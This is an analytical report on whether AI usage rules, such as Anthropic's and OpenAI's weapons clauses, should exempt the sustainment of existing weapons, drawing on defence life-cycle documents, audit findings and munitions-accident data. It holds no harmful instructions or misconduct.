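# Should restrictions on AI weapons work exempt the upkeep of existing arsenals?

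## What sustainment is and what an exemption would permit

Some AI developers forbid people to use their models to develop weapons, and some states and campaigners want similar limits. This report calls any such rule, whether a company or a parliament writes it, an AI weapons restriction. Most of the world's weapons, however, left development long ago, and people now inspect them, repair them, patch their software and replace ageing parts. Defence officials call this work sustainment, and this report uses "upkeep" to mean the same thing. A sustainment exemption is a clause, or a settled reading of a rule, that lets AI help with upkeep while other weapons work stays restricted. Hardly anyone has written about whether AI rules should contain one, so much of the evidence comes from arms control, export control and defence law.

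Suppose the battery in one type of missile keeps failing inspection, and an engineer at a repair depot gives an AI model the test records and asks it why. The rule she works under forbids "weapons development". Does that rule allow the model to help?

On a plain reading, the engineer's request is upkeep, because other engineers finished developing the missile years ago and she wants it to do only what it did then. But that answer may change with what the model finds. The test bench may be out of calibration and the batteries fine, or one batch may have bad seals and the depot needs to order another. Or the cells may have aged, their maker may have closed, and every cell now on sale may differ from the originals in weight and output. Somebody would then have to design a new battery and prove that it works. If the new battery also lets the missile fly further, the depot has made an improvement,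 which is a change that gives a weapon more capability than it had in its approved configuration (the documented design and performance to which an armed force accepted it into service). No one could tell from the engineer's first question which of these cases would apply.

### Where upkeep sits in a weapon's life

The clearest public accounts of how a weapon moves from concept to disposal are American. Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* describes the Pentagon's procedure for large conventional programmes, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Nuclear weapons life cycle* (2021) describes the procedure for warheads. Their stages correspond roughly as follows.

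| Stage | Conventional weapon | Nuclear warhead |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Comparing options, building prototypes | Phases 1 and 2 |
| Design | Engineering development | Phases 2A and 3 |
| Testing | Developmental tests, then operational tests | Within Phases 3 and 5 |
| Production | A low rate first, then the full rate | Phases 4 to 6 |
| Fielding | Delivery to units | Phase 6 |
| Sustainment | Operations and support | Phase 6 |
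| Upgrade | Operations and support | Phases 6.1 to 6.6 |
| Disposal | Operations and support | Phase 7 |

In both columns, sustainment shares its official phase with the activities next to it. On the conventional side, operations and support starts when the first unit receives the first weapon, while the factory is still building the rest, so the same production line can make spare parts and parts for new missiles in the same week. Operations and support also includes upgrades. According to Defense Acquisition University, engineers in this phase insert new technology "to maintain or improve system performance". What the Pentagon calls a modification can range from one replaced component to an investment the size of a major weapons programme.

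The Pentagon's cost categories also mix upkeep with improvement. Operating and support costs make up about 70 percent of a weapon's lifetime cost, according to *Weapon System Sustainment* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. One of the five categories in that total is "continuing system improvements", meaning changes to hardware and software that keep a weapon working and up to date. A drafter who used the Pentagon's budget heading to define upkeep would therefore exempt many improvements.

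The overlap is even clearer with warheads. Phase 6 includes a small development programme of its own, which runs from concept assessment (6.1) through design options, engineering and first production to full-scale production of refurbished warheads (6.6). Sandia Lab News, the newspaper of one of the US weapons laboratories, distinguishes this "6.X" process, which has guided larger, non-routine changes since 1999, from the ordinary Phase 6 process, which covers routine maintenance and annual assessment. At step 6.1, a joint group of project officers decides whether a proposal needs a formal study or counts as a maintenance action outside the 6.X process. The officers therefore already separate upkeep from larger changes case by case, using the design documents. An AI rule that exempted "Phase 6 work" would cover both without making that distinction.

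Disposal gets less attention, but a careless drafter could leave it out of the exemption. A rule that let AI help keep an old shell in service but not help take it apart safely would put the priorities in the wrong order.

### The kinds of work

Sustainment starts with inspection, which finds the faults that need repair. The depot's battery test is an example for conventional weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, tests a warhead's components for as long as the warhead is in service.

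Sustainment also includes repair. In 2025 a US Air Force C-17 suffered heavy damage, and its maintenance group and a university institute together used robots to form a new nose panel (photograph in DefenseScoop, *Air Force explores AI tools to predict aircraft failures, strengthen sustainment*, 2026). The C-17 is a cargo aircraft, but American usage counts it as a weapon system, so a rule about "weapons" will have to specify whether such aircraft are included. Nuclear repairs are often just as mundane, such as a crew mending the launch equipment in a missile silo.

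Supplying spare parts is a separate kind of upkeep, and often the hardest for old weapons. The Air Force plans to fly the B-52 bomber through the 2050s, long after many of its original suppliers have gone. Nuclear missiles have the same problem. Air, a company that sells software for tracking parts and repairs, recently won a $31 million contract to support the Minuteman III intercontinental missile and the wider force around it, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Air, Fathom Seek to Transform Navy Maintenance Capabilities*.

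Software needs support as well. A software update would fix one of the main maintenance problems with CROWS, a remotely operated gun mount used by the US Army. GAO estimates that the update would save more than $130 million over the roughly 30 years the mount has left, but as of April 2026 the Army had not finished installing it. Some of the most important nuclear software is outside the weapon, in the simulation codes that laboratories use to judge whether a warhead would still work. Those codes have to be right because the United States keeps its warheads safe and reliable without explosive tests, a practice known as stockpile stewardship.

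The last task is replacing parts that age however well they are maintained. Rubber hardens and metal fatigues. Tritium, a radioactive gas in many warheads, decays by half about every twelve years, so crews must replenish it. When enough parts are ageing, the owner runs a life extension, a programme that refurbishes or replaces them so that the weapon can serve beyond its planned lifetime. Conventional aircraft and missiles go through these programmes, and so do warheads. NNSA (2019) placed all its warhead life extensions in Phase 6.

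### What AI does in this work

The best-established use is predicting failures. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022) explains the idea with a tyre. You can drive until it bursts, which may wreck the suspension too. You can change it every 30,000 miles or three years, whatever its condition, and throw away some good tyres. Or you can use predictive maintenance, which combines sensor readings with the history of similar tyres so that you can change it shortly before it would fail. GAO notes that this does not always need AI. Railways, hauliers and airlines also use predictive maintenance.

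A Pentagon roadmap by Gaskins, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defense*, describes sensors and assisted vision that find flaws before equipment fails, with learning algorithms that then set the maintenance schedule. Large language models, which work on text, are suited to maintenance paperwork. Air and its partner Fathom5 are offering the US Navy a system that they say lets sailors search technical manuals, check whether a part is in stock or find another vendor by typing a question in ordinary English. DefenseScoop reports that the Air Force division that runs the KC-46 tanker already uses AI to read airworthiness documents faster and flag oddities for its engineers.

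Obsolete parts pose a harder problem. AI can help by searching for someone who still makes the part. *Pentagon Using AI to Address Weapon System Readiness Challenges* (Luckenbaugh, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is building a tool for this, to accompany one called Monument, which identifies the missing parts that do most to keep weapons out of service. AI can also take a larger role by designing a substitute, which the depot engineer's battery may eventually need. A restriction could sensibly allow the search but still require further review of the design.

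Work on old software divides in a similar way. A coding model can explain a program whose programmers have retired and propose a fix, or it can add a function the program never had. The CROWS case is a reason not to expect too much from these models, though. The Army had a remedy but was slow to get it onto the guns, and a coding model would not have sped that up.

Modelling how materials age is the most important use of AI in maintaining warheads, and it shows most clearly why an exemption is difficult. The Department of Energy's *AI*, an undated overview of NNSA's work, describes fast AI approximations of slow physics simulations and "digital twins", computer replicas of existing weapons that predict how they will age. It also says that AI might drastically cut the time it takes to field a new weapon. Because a model that has learned how a material behaves can serve either purpose, a rule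 here has to classify the task a tool is used for rather than the tool itself.

### How far it has spread

The US military was slow to adopt predictive maintenance. The Pentagon issued its first policy on it in 2002. Twenty years later, GAO found that the services had not fully implemented it on any weapon system in its audit, which excluded drones and the F-35 fighter. Aircraft were ahead because some had carried suitable sensors from the start. The Army had equipped all its Apache and Black Hawk helicopters, but no Army aircraft regularly used the forecasts to replace parts or postpone scheduled work. The Navy had tried the method and measured the crew's response to the prompts on only one ship, the destroyer USS Mason. A Navy instruction of January 2022 required predictive maintenance on ships and submarines wherever feasible and cost-effective, but allowed exclusions for nuclear propulsion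 and ballistic missile systems.

GAO made 16 recommendations, and by January 2026 its public tracker listed nine as closed and seven as open. Six of the open ones are for a service to set measurable goals or monitor results. GAO had found that the services could offer encouraging examples but little systematic measurement. This matters for any argument that bases an exemption on the benefits of AI maintenance, because several of the organisations that would benefit still lack a settled way to measure those benefits.

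Airforce Technology's *StandardAero wins USAF predictive maintenance deal for F100-220 engines* reports that one contractor's machine-learning forecasting tools now cover five types of Air Force engine, including those in the B-52 and in more than 175 F-15 fighters. The Air Force is experimenting with tools that identify which parts are most likely to ground an F-16, and it expects to bring AI-enabled maintenance to the B-52 within a year. But in July 2026 its officials told DefenseScoop and other reporters that most of their AI sustainment work was still at the experimental or market research stage.

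The need for better upkeep is clear. Availability, the share of a fleet that is fit for use at a given time, is poor for some of the most expensive weapons in service. Military Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026) gives the F-35's figure in its title, against a target of 65 percent by 2030. It is less clear that AI is what the fleets lack. Luckenbaugh reports that Patrick Kelleher, the Pentagon official responsible for materiel readiness, said in May 2026 that AI was helping with parts but that the department did not have enough people to fit them, and he saw no short-term fix. On present evidence, an exemption would mostly permit forecasts, searches and document work. That could change quickly, so a drafter should write for the deeper uses as well.

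### Which rules an exemption could attach to

A usage policy sets a developer's general terms for the people who use its models. The developer can rewrite it at will and enforces it mainly by cutting off access. A contract binds one customer and can be much more exact. It could name the depot, the missile and the documents that define the missile's approved configuration. Because outsiders may never see the contract, it is a convenient place to put an exemption, but the public would have difficulty scrutinizing it.

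A model's own instructions are the guidance its developer or operator gives it about what to help with. They apply when the engineer asks about her battery, and the model has to rely on what she has typed because it cannot inspect the missile. These layers can also conflict. A contract that permits upkeep is of little use to her if the model has instructions to refuse anything that mentions a missile.

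Laws have the widest reach because they can bind both developers and users, including those who build their own systems. Many failure-prediction tools are specialised programs trained on engine data. The usage policy of a company that sells a general-purpose language model covers these tools only if they run on its model, but a statute could cover both the tools and the language model.

All four kinds of restriction concern AI that helps people work on weapons, not AI inside weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which Gaskins summarises, governs autonomous functions in weapon systems and requires senior officials to review some of them, but it does not cover an engineer asking a chatbot about a battery.

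### The arguments in brief

Supporters of an exemption argue that badly maintained weapons endanger their own crews and bystanders and may fail when needed. They also argue that a state that loses confidence in its ageing weapons may feel pressed to strike first, which would undermine deterrence stability, the condition in which no side expects to gain by striking first or feels pressed to do so. Finally, they say that allies may depend for their defence on weapons that a restriction would leave out of service.

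Opponents answer that anyone who wants AI help with a new weapon will learn to call the work maintenance. They also object that an exemption for existing arsenals, the weapons already fielded or stockpiled when a restriction takes effect, favours the states that armed themselves first. Their last objection is the problem the depot engineer faced, that upkeep turns into improvement by small steps and nobody can reliably say at what point it does.

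## What AI developers' weapons rules say about upkeep

Whether the depot engineer may ask an AI model about her batteries depends first on the wording of the rule she works under. One way to read such a rule is to list its verbs (develop, test, sell), their objects (weapons, components, software) and its exceptions. She can then check whether a verb and an object together cover each job she might do, and whether an exception permits it. For example, she could probably fit a new type of battery if the rule bans "developing weapons", but probably not if it bans "modifying weapons".

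This kind of reading has limits, because the company that wrote a usage policy also decides what it means when it suspends an account. A reading that would persuade a judge won't help the engineer much if the developer disagrees, but until the developer rules on her case, she has only the wording to go on.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both restrict weapons work. Anthropic lists forbidden tasks in detail, while OpenAI names three broad activities. Neither company's policy explicitly exempts or forbids weapons maintenance.

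### Anthropic's verbs

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (effective 12 November 2026) has a section headed "Do Not Develop or Design Weapons". Users may not "develop, produce, modify, design, or test" weapons or "weapons functionalities of weapons systems". They also may not develop or operate software or components for testing or operating weapons; Anthropic's examples are targeting and fire control. The rest of the section covers arming drones and vehicles, buying or selling weapons illegally, and most work on biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

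The word "test" in the rule could bar the engineer's opening request, which is for an explanation of why the batteries keep failing inspection. Beside "develop" and "design", "test" most naturally means trying out a new weapon, but on its own it could cover every routine check in the depot. Even under the broader reading, she could fairly argue that her request is allowed, because the depot has already run the tests and she only wants help with the results.

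Her other jobs are harder to justify under Anthropic's rules. If the fault is in the test bench, she may not use Claude to correct the program that runs it, even if the correction is routine, because the program is software for testing weapons. If the battery's cells have aged and she needs a substitute, Claude may not help her develop one, because the new battery would be a component for operating a weapon. This holds even if the missile will fly as far as before. But Claude may help her find a firm that still sells the original battery, because Anthropic forbids buying conventional weapons only when the purchase is illegal.

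These answers depend on whether the engineer is making something new for the weapon, not on whether the work sustains the weapon or adds to its capability. A programmer who used Claude to write the delayed maintenance update for CROWS, the US Army's gun mount, would probably still be developing software for the operation of a weapon.

Anthropic's wording restricts less of the upkeep of aircraft and ships than of munitions. The phrase "weapons functionalities of weapons systems" implies that a weapons system has other functions too, and Anthropic's examples all relate closely to shooting. A fighter's engine or a cargo aircraft's nose panel is not obviously a weapons functionality, so much of the predictive maintenance that the US Air Force buys would fall outside the phrase. A missile is harder to divide this way, since nearly every part of it exists to deliver the warhead.

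For nuclear weapons, Anthropic uses different verbs, including "acquire", "operate" and "test", and applies them to delivery mechanisms as well. This rule does not include the word "illegally", so a government is not exempt because it owns its missiles lawfully. Software that helped an air force find parts for its intercontinental missiles might therefore break the rule, although a spare valve is arguably not a delivery mechanism.

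A user might also argue that Anthropic's weapons section allows maintenance because it leaves out the word "maintain". Anthropic used that word in the section on deceptive campaigns, which forbids users to "build, improve, maintain, or contribute to" the tools that such campaigns need. This is a decent argument, but the weapons section also has no exemption at the end, and Anthropic wrote exemptions elsewhere. The section on hacking ends by allowing authorised security research, and the section on surveillance ends by allowing, among other things, fraud detection and journalism. The list in the weapons section also opens with "This includes", so Anthropic can object to tasks that are not on it. On balance, the section probably doesn't cover returning a weapon to its approved configuration with existing parts, but it probably does cover writing software or designing parts for the weapon, whatever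 the purpose.

Two other passages in the policy do not exempt upkeep, though they may appear to. In the first, Anthropic writes that its rules "do not categorically prohibit use by any particular industry or line of business". ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, lists that sentence among the November changes. A missile manufacturer can therefore be a customer, but the same sentence requires the use to comply with the policy, so the engineer is still bound by the same restrictions.

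The other passage concerns AI connected to dangerous machinery. Anthropic sets extra safety requirements for such systems but exempts "monitoring, sensing, or reporting on equipment without controlling it", which sounds very much like predictive maintenance. However, the exemption applies only to the extra requirements, and Anthropic adds a reminder there that its general prohibitions cover weapons.

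A user who stays within the policy may still get no answer, because Anthropic runs automatic safeguards that can block an output. It notes that a block does not by itself mean the user has broken a rule. It names two programmes through which users can apply for adjusted safeguards, one for computer security and one for the life sciences. A similar programme for people who repair weapons would be one way to run an exemption for upkeep.

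### How the wording changed, and why

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) forbade users to "produce, modify, design, market, or distribute" weapons. By March 2026, the verbs had changed to "produce, modify, design, or illegally acquire", according to the copy in ConductAtlas' *Universal Prohibition on Weapons Development*. That version had separate items on delivery processes, on evading regulatory controls, and on making high-yield explosives or weapons of mass destruction.

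All three versions include "modify", which is a problem for upkeep because the Pentagon calls even the replacement of one component a modification. The November 2026 text added "test" and the item on software and components. Under the March 2026 wording, the engineer could have asked Claude to correct her test-bench program, and none of the listed verbs would have applied.

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), posted on 8 October, describes most of the revisions as clarifications of existing rules. It says they drew on misuse the company had seen over the past year, including in weapons development. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) gives a more specific reason, which is that people had tried to build guidance and control software for weapons with Anthropic's models. La Opinión's *Anthropic actualiza las reglas de Claude y prohíbe el maltrato extremo* (2026) reports much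 the same.

Developing guidance software is very different from checking a battery. If Anthropic had such projects in mind and meant mainly to clarify, then upkeep it allowed in September should still be allowed in December. But the new wording is much broader than the stated reason, and Anthropic is free to enforce it as written. A depot manager planning several years ahead would be unwise to rely on the reason alone.

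Anthropic has tried exempting support work in another field. Its 2024 policy banned official law enforcement applications but made exceptions for "back office uses", such as internal training, document summaries and accounting, and for some work on missing persons. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) said that these exceptions had occasionally made it difficult to understand what the company permitted. The company rewrote the section but said that what it allowed had not changed. This is weak evidence about weapons, but the difficulty would probably recur in a depot, where a document summary may be a stock list or the specification for a new part.

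### Contracts with governments

Anthropic's policy also lets the company tailor its restrictions to the mission and legal powers of "certain governmental customers" if it judges the contract's limits and safeguards adequate. The 2024 policy had the same clause. Anthropic could therefore exempt a government depot's upkeep work without changing the public policy.

Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), a support article of 16 March, suggests that the company was not then inclined to exempt upkeep. The article's only example of a tailored permission is foreign intelligence analysis by carefully selected agencies. All other restrictions remain, including those on "the design or use of weapons". Repair is neither design nor use in ordinary English, but in US export-control law "use" includes maintenance and repair. The ambiguity matters little here because the phrase only summarises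 the policy's restrictions, which at that date included the verb "modify".

The article limits these arrangements to models at AI Safety Level 2, a lower tier in Anthropic's scheme for matching safeguards to a model's capabilities. The November policy repeats the contract clause but omits that limit and the list of restrictions that must remain, so a later contract could go further. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon concerned mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, so it also leaves open how the rules apply to upkeep.

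Anthropic also publishes what it considers before it tailors terms:

- whether the model suits the proposed use
- the agency's legal authority
- the agency's willingness to keep talking to Anthropic
- the safeguards against misuse and mistakes
- the independent and democratic oversight of the agency and its use of AI

Most of these criteria concern the customer, and none covers whether the work would make a weapon more capable. A request for a new warhead from an agency with excellent oversight could therefore score better than a request to check for corrosion from a poorly supervised one. An exemption for upkeep would also need a test of the task itself.

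### OpenAI's three activities

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November 2026, forbid the use of its services for "weapons development, procurement, or use". The ban covers conventional, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) contain the same wording.

Development, procurement and use are stages in a weapon's life, but most upkeep happens after an armed force buys a weapon and before it fires it. On a plain reading, OpenAI's clause therefore does not cover inspection and repair. Still, a depot that orders spare missile batteries is arguably procuring weapons, and an engineer who designs a new battery is arguably developing them. If OpenAI interpreted "use" in the export-control sense, the clause would cover inspection and repair too.

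One policy can allow a job that the other prohibits. This is based on the most likely reading of each policy for a conventional missile, leaving aside any contract or special approval.

| Job | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining battery test results | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| Swapping a worn part for an identical one | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| Correcting the test bench's software | Barred | Unclear |
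| Finding a legal supplier of the old battery | Allowed | Possibly barred as procurement |
| Designing a new battery of equal performance | Barred | Possibly barred as development |
| Patching the missile's guidance software | Barred | Possibly barred as development |

However, OpenAI's policy also forbids use for "national security, law enforcement, or intelligence purposes without our review and approval", which matters more for anyone who works for an armed force. Missile maintenance serves a national security purpose on almost any view, so the engineer would need approval for every row of the table, and probably also for routine tasks such as drawing up the cleaning rota.

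OpenAI can also grant partners case-by-case exceptions to some of its restrictions, based on the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. Each exception applies only to the approved partner, use and conditions, and may require written terms. This would suit upkeep fairly well, because the terms could name one missile and one set of tasks, but it would be slow if every depot had to apply separately. Any user can appeal an enforcement decision, but the policy describes no appeal against a refusal to approve a use.

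Another rule could affect predictive maintenance even after approval. OpenAI forbids automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas that include national security and the safety components of products. This would allow forecasts that flag an engine for a mechanic to inspect, but probably not a system that cleared aircraft to fly without anyone checking its conclusions.

Until January 2024, OpenAI banned both "weapons development" and "military and warfare", as Biddle reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). The wider ban would have covered nearly all upkeep by armed forces, because it applied regardless of what the soldier or contractor was doing. Once OpenAI removed it, the distinction between developing weapons and using them became important.

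Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of science and technology at Lancaster University, disputed at the time that such a gap exists. IBTimes UK, in *Why Is Tech Giant OpenAI Weakening Firm's Stance Against Business With Militaries?*, quoted her as calling it "disingenuous" to contribute to warfighting platforms while claiming no part in developing or using weapons. A developer that repairs bombers and says it has nothing to do with bombing has no good answer to her. Her objection has less force against a developer that admits it helps existing weapons work and wants only to stop AI from producing new or better ones. Anyone writing an exemption should therefore say whether the rule is meant to keep the developer from contributing to weapons at all or only to prevent new or better ones.

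### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

In 2026 OpenAI signed an agreement with the US Department of War (the Pentagon). OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) lists three contractual restrictions. The department may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons systems, or for high-stakes automated decisions. None of the three concerns weapons development or upkeep.

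It is unclear whether the department may therefore use the models for any work on weapons. The usage policy might still apply alongside the contract, or the contract might replace the policy's weapons clause. The Intercept (2026) reported in March that OpenAI had released only snippets of the contract. An update that month to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) added explicit terms on the surveillance of people in the United States and said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement. The update responded to critics worried about spying, and nobody seems to have pressed OpenAI in the same way about maintenance depots.

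The safeguards OpenAI has described reflect the same concerns. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI's Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*, the models run only in the cloud, OpenAI staff with security clearances stay involved, and the company runs classifiers (programs that sort and flag uses) to check that nobody crosses its red lines. A classifier built to detect mass surveillance is not designed to tell whether an engineer is restoring a missile's range or extending it. To permit upkeep but forbid improvement, OpenAI would need to build a check that compares the engineer's work with the missile's approved configuration.

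### Plutonium research at Los Alamos

The requests discussed so far are imagined, but there is a real case at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that its reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, would run on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer, now a classified machine. Researchers have reportedly used the models to study how plutonium ages. OpenAI had earlier described its partnership with the laboratory as bioscience research and said it saw room for closer work with the national laboratories.

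Plutonium forms the core of the warheads in the US stockpile, and studying how it ages is part of judging whether those warheads still work. This is fairly pure sustainment, because it checks whether a weapon remains as designed without changing it. But the same knowledge could also help someone design new warheads.

The Los Alamos research on ageing could fit OpenAI's rules in two ways. It may fall outside "weapons development, procurement, or use" and so have needed no exception, in which case other laboratories could expect the weapons clause not to block similar work. Or it may fall inside, and OpenAI made an exception for a partner it trusted. Other laboratories could then infer nothing from the Los Alamos case, because an exception covers only the partner that receives it.

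Anthropic's current wording would be less permissive. Its nuclear item covers testing and "weapons-critical technology", and gives the production of fissile material and device design as examples. Studying old plutonium produces no fissile material, but simulations used to judge whether a warhead would still explode substitute for testing it, so a cautious reader would ask Anthropic for a contract first.

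When it announced the Venado arrangement, OpenAI promised to review use cases carefully and to have its own researchers with security clearances advise on safety. In its general principles for national security partnerships, published in July 2026, OpenAI rejects a fixed line between offensive and defensive uses, arguing that the same capability can serve either. It asks instead whether a use benefits people, strengthens democratic government and leaves humans in charge of critical decisions. It expects to work with the United States and its allies, though being an ally is not enough by itself.

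The principles do not mention the maintenance of weapons. The nearest guidance is on targeting systems, for which reviewers should consider how close a system comes to the use of force. By that measure, a study of ageing plutonium would raise little concern, because it takes place years before anyone might fire the weapon. The same is true of designing a new warhead. The test is sensible for decisions about killing people, but reviewers cannot use it to determine whether a laboratory is preserving a weapon or improving it.

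OpenAI expects its decisions to build up into "case law", which could in time produce an unwritten exemption for sustainment. Courts publish their judgments, but OpenAI says that it will share its precedents "with the company", subject to legal and security obligations, and that it will communicate any resulting changes to the principles. A depot that wanted to know whether OpenAI had already approved similar work would have to ask OpenAI.

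## The case from safety and reliability

The simplest argument for a sustainment exemption is that the weapons exist whatever AI rules allow, and neglected weapons endanger the people who handle them or live nearby. Because AI can help find faults sooner, the argument goes, a developer that refuses to help increases the danger without removing any weapons.

People can accept this argument without approving of the weapons. A pacifist who lives beside an ammunition depot has as much interest as the general who runs it in upkeep that prevents accidents, but may not share the general's interest in keeping the ammunition working.

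### Safety and reliability are different things

A weapon is safe if it does not go off by accident, and reliable if it works when its owner uses it. Dead batteries in the depot engineer's missile make it unreliable but don't put anyone at the depot in more danger. Leaking batteries that could start a fire are a safety problem.

US nuclear standards treat safety and reliability separately. *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), a review of American warheads by the physicists Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes for the House Armed Services Committee, reprints limits that officials set in 1968. In normal storage and operation, the chance that faulty components set off a nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime. In an accident, such as a fire or a crash, it must not exceed one in a million. Officials do not expect a warhead to stay fully reliable in such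 conditions, so a warhead can meet the second limit even if a fire would ruin it.

Engineers even design some parts to fail, giving up reliability for safety. Modern US warheads contain "weak links", such as capacitors that are needed for detonation but stop working early in a fire, before the heat can defeat the other safety devices.

The same repair often improves both safety and reliability. An engine that fails in flight ends the mission and may kill the crew. A shell with a bad fuse may explode in the gun, or it may land without exploding and kill a farmer years later. The distinction between safety and reliability matters most when work improves only one of them, as much warhead research does.

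### Would a refusal remove any weapons?

Owners can keep a weapon in service long after they learn it is dangerous. The SRAM-A, a short-range nuclear missile carried by American bombers, had a warhead that lacked modern electrical safety devices. From 1974, people repeatedly warned that a fire aboard a bomber, or another aircraft crashing into one, could scatter plutonium or cause a nuclear detonation. *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990) reports that the Air Force took the missile off its alert bombers only in June 1990, after the public had learned of the danger. If sixteen years of warnings did not persuade the government to act, a refusal from a software supplier probably would not have either.

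Refusing AI help with upkeep could have more effect where upkeep has become so difficult or expensive that the owner is already thinking of giving the weapon up. This creates a problem for supporters of an exemption. Refusal does little harm if AI adds little to upkeep. The more upkeep comes to depend on AI, the more harm refusal does, but the more likely it also is to force weapons out of service.

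However, an owner who withdraws a weapon still has to store it until someone dismantles it. Shells are just as explosive after an army retires them, and the army may guard and inspect them less carefully once it no longer needs them. So even a refusal that led to disarmament could make a depot more dangerous for some years.

### What goes wrong in depots

The best public evidence on the danger comes from the Small Arms Survey, a research centre in Geneva that records accidental explosions at munitions sites. *Linking the Unplanned Explosions at Munitions Sites Database to the Global Framework* (Fabre and Watson, 2025) counts 674 incidents in 108 countries between 1979 and 2024, with more than 31,000 people killed or injured. A few disasters account for many of the casualties. The worst year was 2002, mainly because of an explosion in Lagos, Nigeria (Small Arms Survey, *Quick Facts on Unplanned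 Explosions at Munitions Sites (UEMS)*, 2025). In 2021 an explosion in Bata, Equatorial Guinea, killed or injured more than 700 people.

The number of recorded explosions has risen. *Unplanned Explosions at Munitions Sites* (2012) gives 70 incidents from 1987 to 1996, and more than 70 in the two years before it was published. The researchers rely mainly on open sources such as news reports, so better reporting may explain some of the rise.

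The Small Arms Survey's *Unplanned Explosions at Munitions Sites (UEMS)* includes explosions of properly stored ammunition in its definition of an incident, so these totals do not measure neglect. The causes are more informative. The first two columns below come from Fabre and Watson, and the third is a rough judgement of what AI could add. The percentages are shares of all incidents.

| Cause | Share | What AI might add |
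|---|---|---|
| Unknown or undisclosed | 28.9% | Unclear |
| Handling errors and bad working practices | 21.2% | Clearer procedures, better training |
| Failure to allow for outside conditions and events | 17.8% | Warnings from weather and temperature data |
| Unsuitable storage | 14.5% | Little, since the depot needs better buildings |
| Poor security | 9.5% | Some help with monitoring |
| Deterioration that nobody was checking for | 8% | Forecasts of which batches are decaying |

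The argument's third step best fits the last row, which is the smallest, at about 54 explosions in 46 years. That is still a lot, and some of the unknown cases may belong there too. But a depot that bought forecasting software and changed nothing else would not address most of the recorded causes.

People often already know about the danger. In 2009 Cyprus seized a shipload of munitions on its way from Iran to Syria and stacked 98 containers of it in the open at a naval base. The containers sat there through two more summers. In July 2011 they exploded, killing 13 people and wrecking the island's largest power station. Officers had warned about the storage, and one container had visibly swollen days before. An AI forecast would have given the government a warning it already had.

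The cause of a more recent fire is less clear. In February 2026 a police ammunition store in Surin, Thailand, burned for hours, and people felt the blasts three kilometres away. Hilotin (2026) reports in *Multiple blasts hit Thailand's Border Patrol Police ammo depot in Surin* that officials suspected hot weather and poor ventilation but had not ruled out sabotage. If heat was the cause, a cheap thermometer with an alarm might have helped as much as a sophisticated AI model.

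### Upkeep can cause accidents too

Maintenance can cause the accidents it is meant to prevent. On 18 September 1980, airmen were restoring the pressure in one of the tanks of a Titan II, a nuclear missile that stood fully fuelled in a silo near Damascus, Arkansas. The job was routine, but one of them dropped a heavy socket from his wrench. It fell down the silo, bounced and punctured a fuel tank, which began to leak.

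The Air Force evacuated the site and spent hours deciding what to do. Early the next morning the missile exploded, killing one airman, injuring 21 other people and throwing the warhead out of the silo. The warhead's safety features worked, and it did not detonate or leak radioactive material.

No maintenance forecast could have predicted the dropped socket. Predictive maintenance might still help by showing which visits a crew can safely skip, since fewer visits mean fewer chances to drop something into a silo. But a manager relying on the same forecast could also skip a visit that the missile needed. The Titan II's liquid fuel was dangerous even with good upkeep, and the Air Force removed the last of these missiles from service in 1987.

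Inspection and disposal still kill people. In July 2026 an explosion during an inspection of an Indonesian army depot killed one soldier and injured six others, as Xinhua's *1 dead, 6 injured in explosion at Indonesian Army ammunition depot* (2026) reported. A month earlier, a rocket exploded during research work at a Turkish disposal site, killing two employees of a private company, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ammunition facility blast in Kırıkkale kills two*. Investigators had not explained either accident when the reports appeared. These accidents are a reason to want safer methods of upkeep, which AI might help design, but they also show that more upkeep does not always reduce danger.

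### What better computing has found before

The best precedent for the third step predates modern AI. In the late 1980s, faster supercomputers let American weapons scientists simulate warhead accidents in three dimensions instead of two. The older calculations proved inadequate and in some cases misleading. Drell and colleagues explain that, for some warheads, the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation was greater than previously believed.

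Better computing had therefore revealed a danger in weapons already in service, and supporters of an exemption hope AI will do the same. But the scientists had also trusted the worse calculations for years, and a fast but inaccurate AI model could mislead scientists into thinking weapons are safe in the same way.

AI tools for this kind of work exist. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025) describes a model with three billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) that predicts when and how materials will break. The model covers five materials, including steel, tungsten and a plastic-bonded explosive. Conventional fracture simulations are slow, and earlier AI models needed retraining for each material, so a single model for all five would be an improvement.

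Cracks in an ageing explosive could make a weapon less safe, less reliable or both, so this model is relevant to upkeep. However, the laboratory calls the results preliminary and lists weapons design as one of the uses. It has not published a case in which the model found a dangerous fault that inspectors had missed. The evidence for conventional weapons is no better, since GAO found that the US services had mostly not measured what predictive maintenance achieved.

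### How much do old warheads depend on AI?

Warheads seem to offer the strongest case for AI, because the United States no longer explodes them in tests. The main question is how the plutonium core, called the pit, changes as it ages. Plutonium's radioactive decay slowly damages the metal around each decaying atom, though the metal partly repairs itself.

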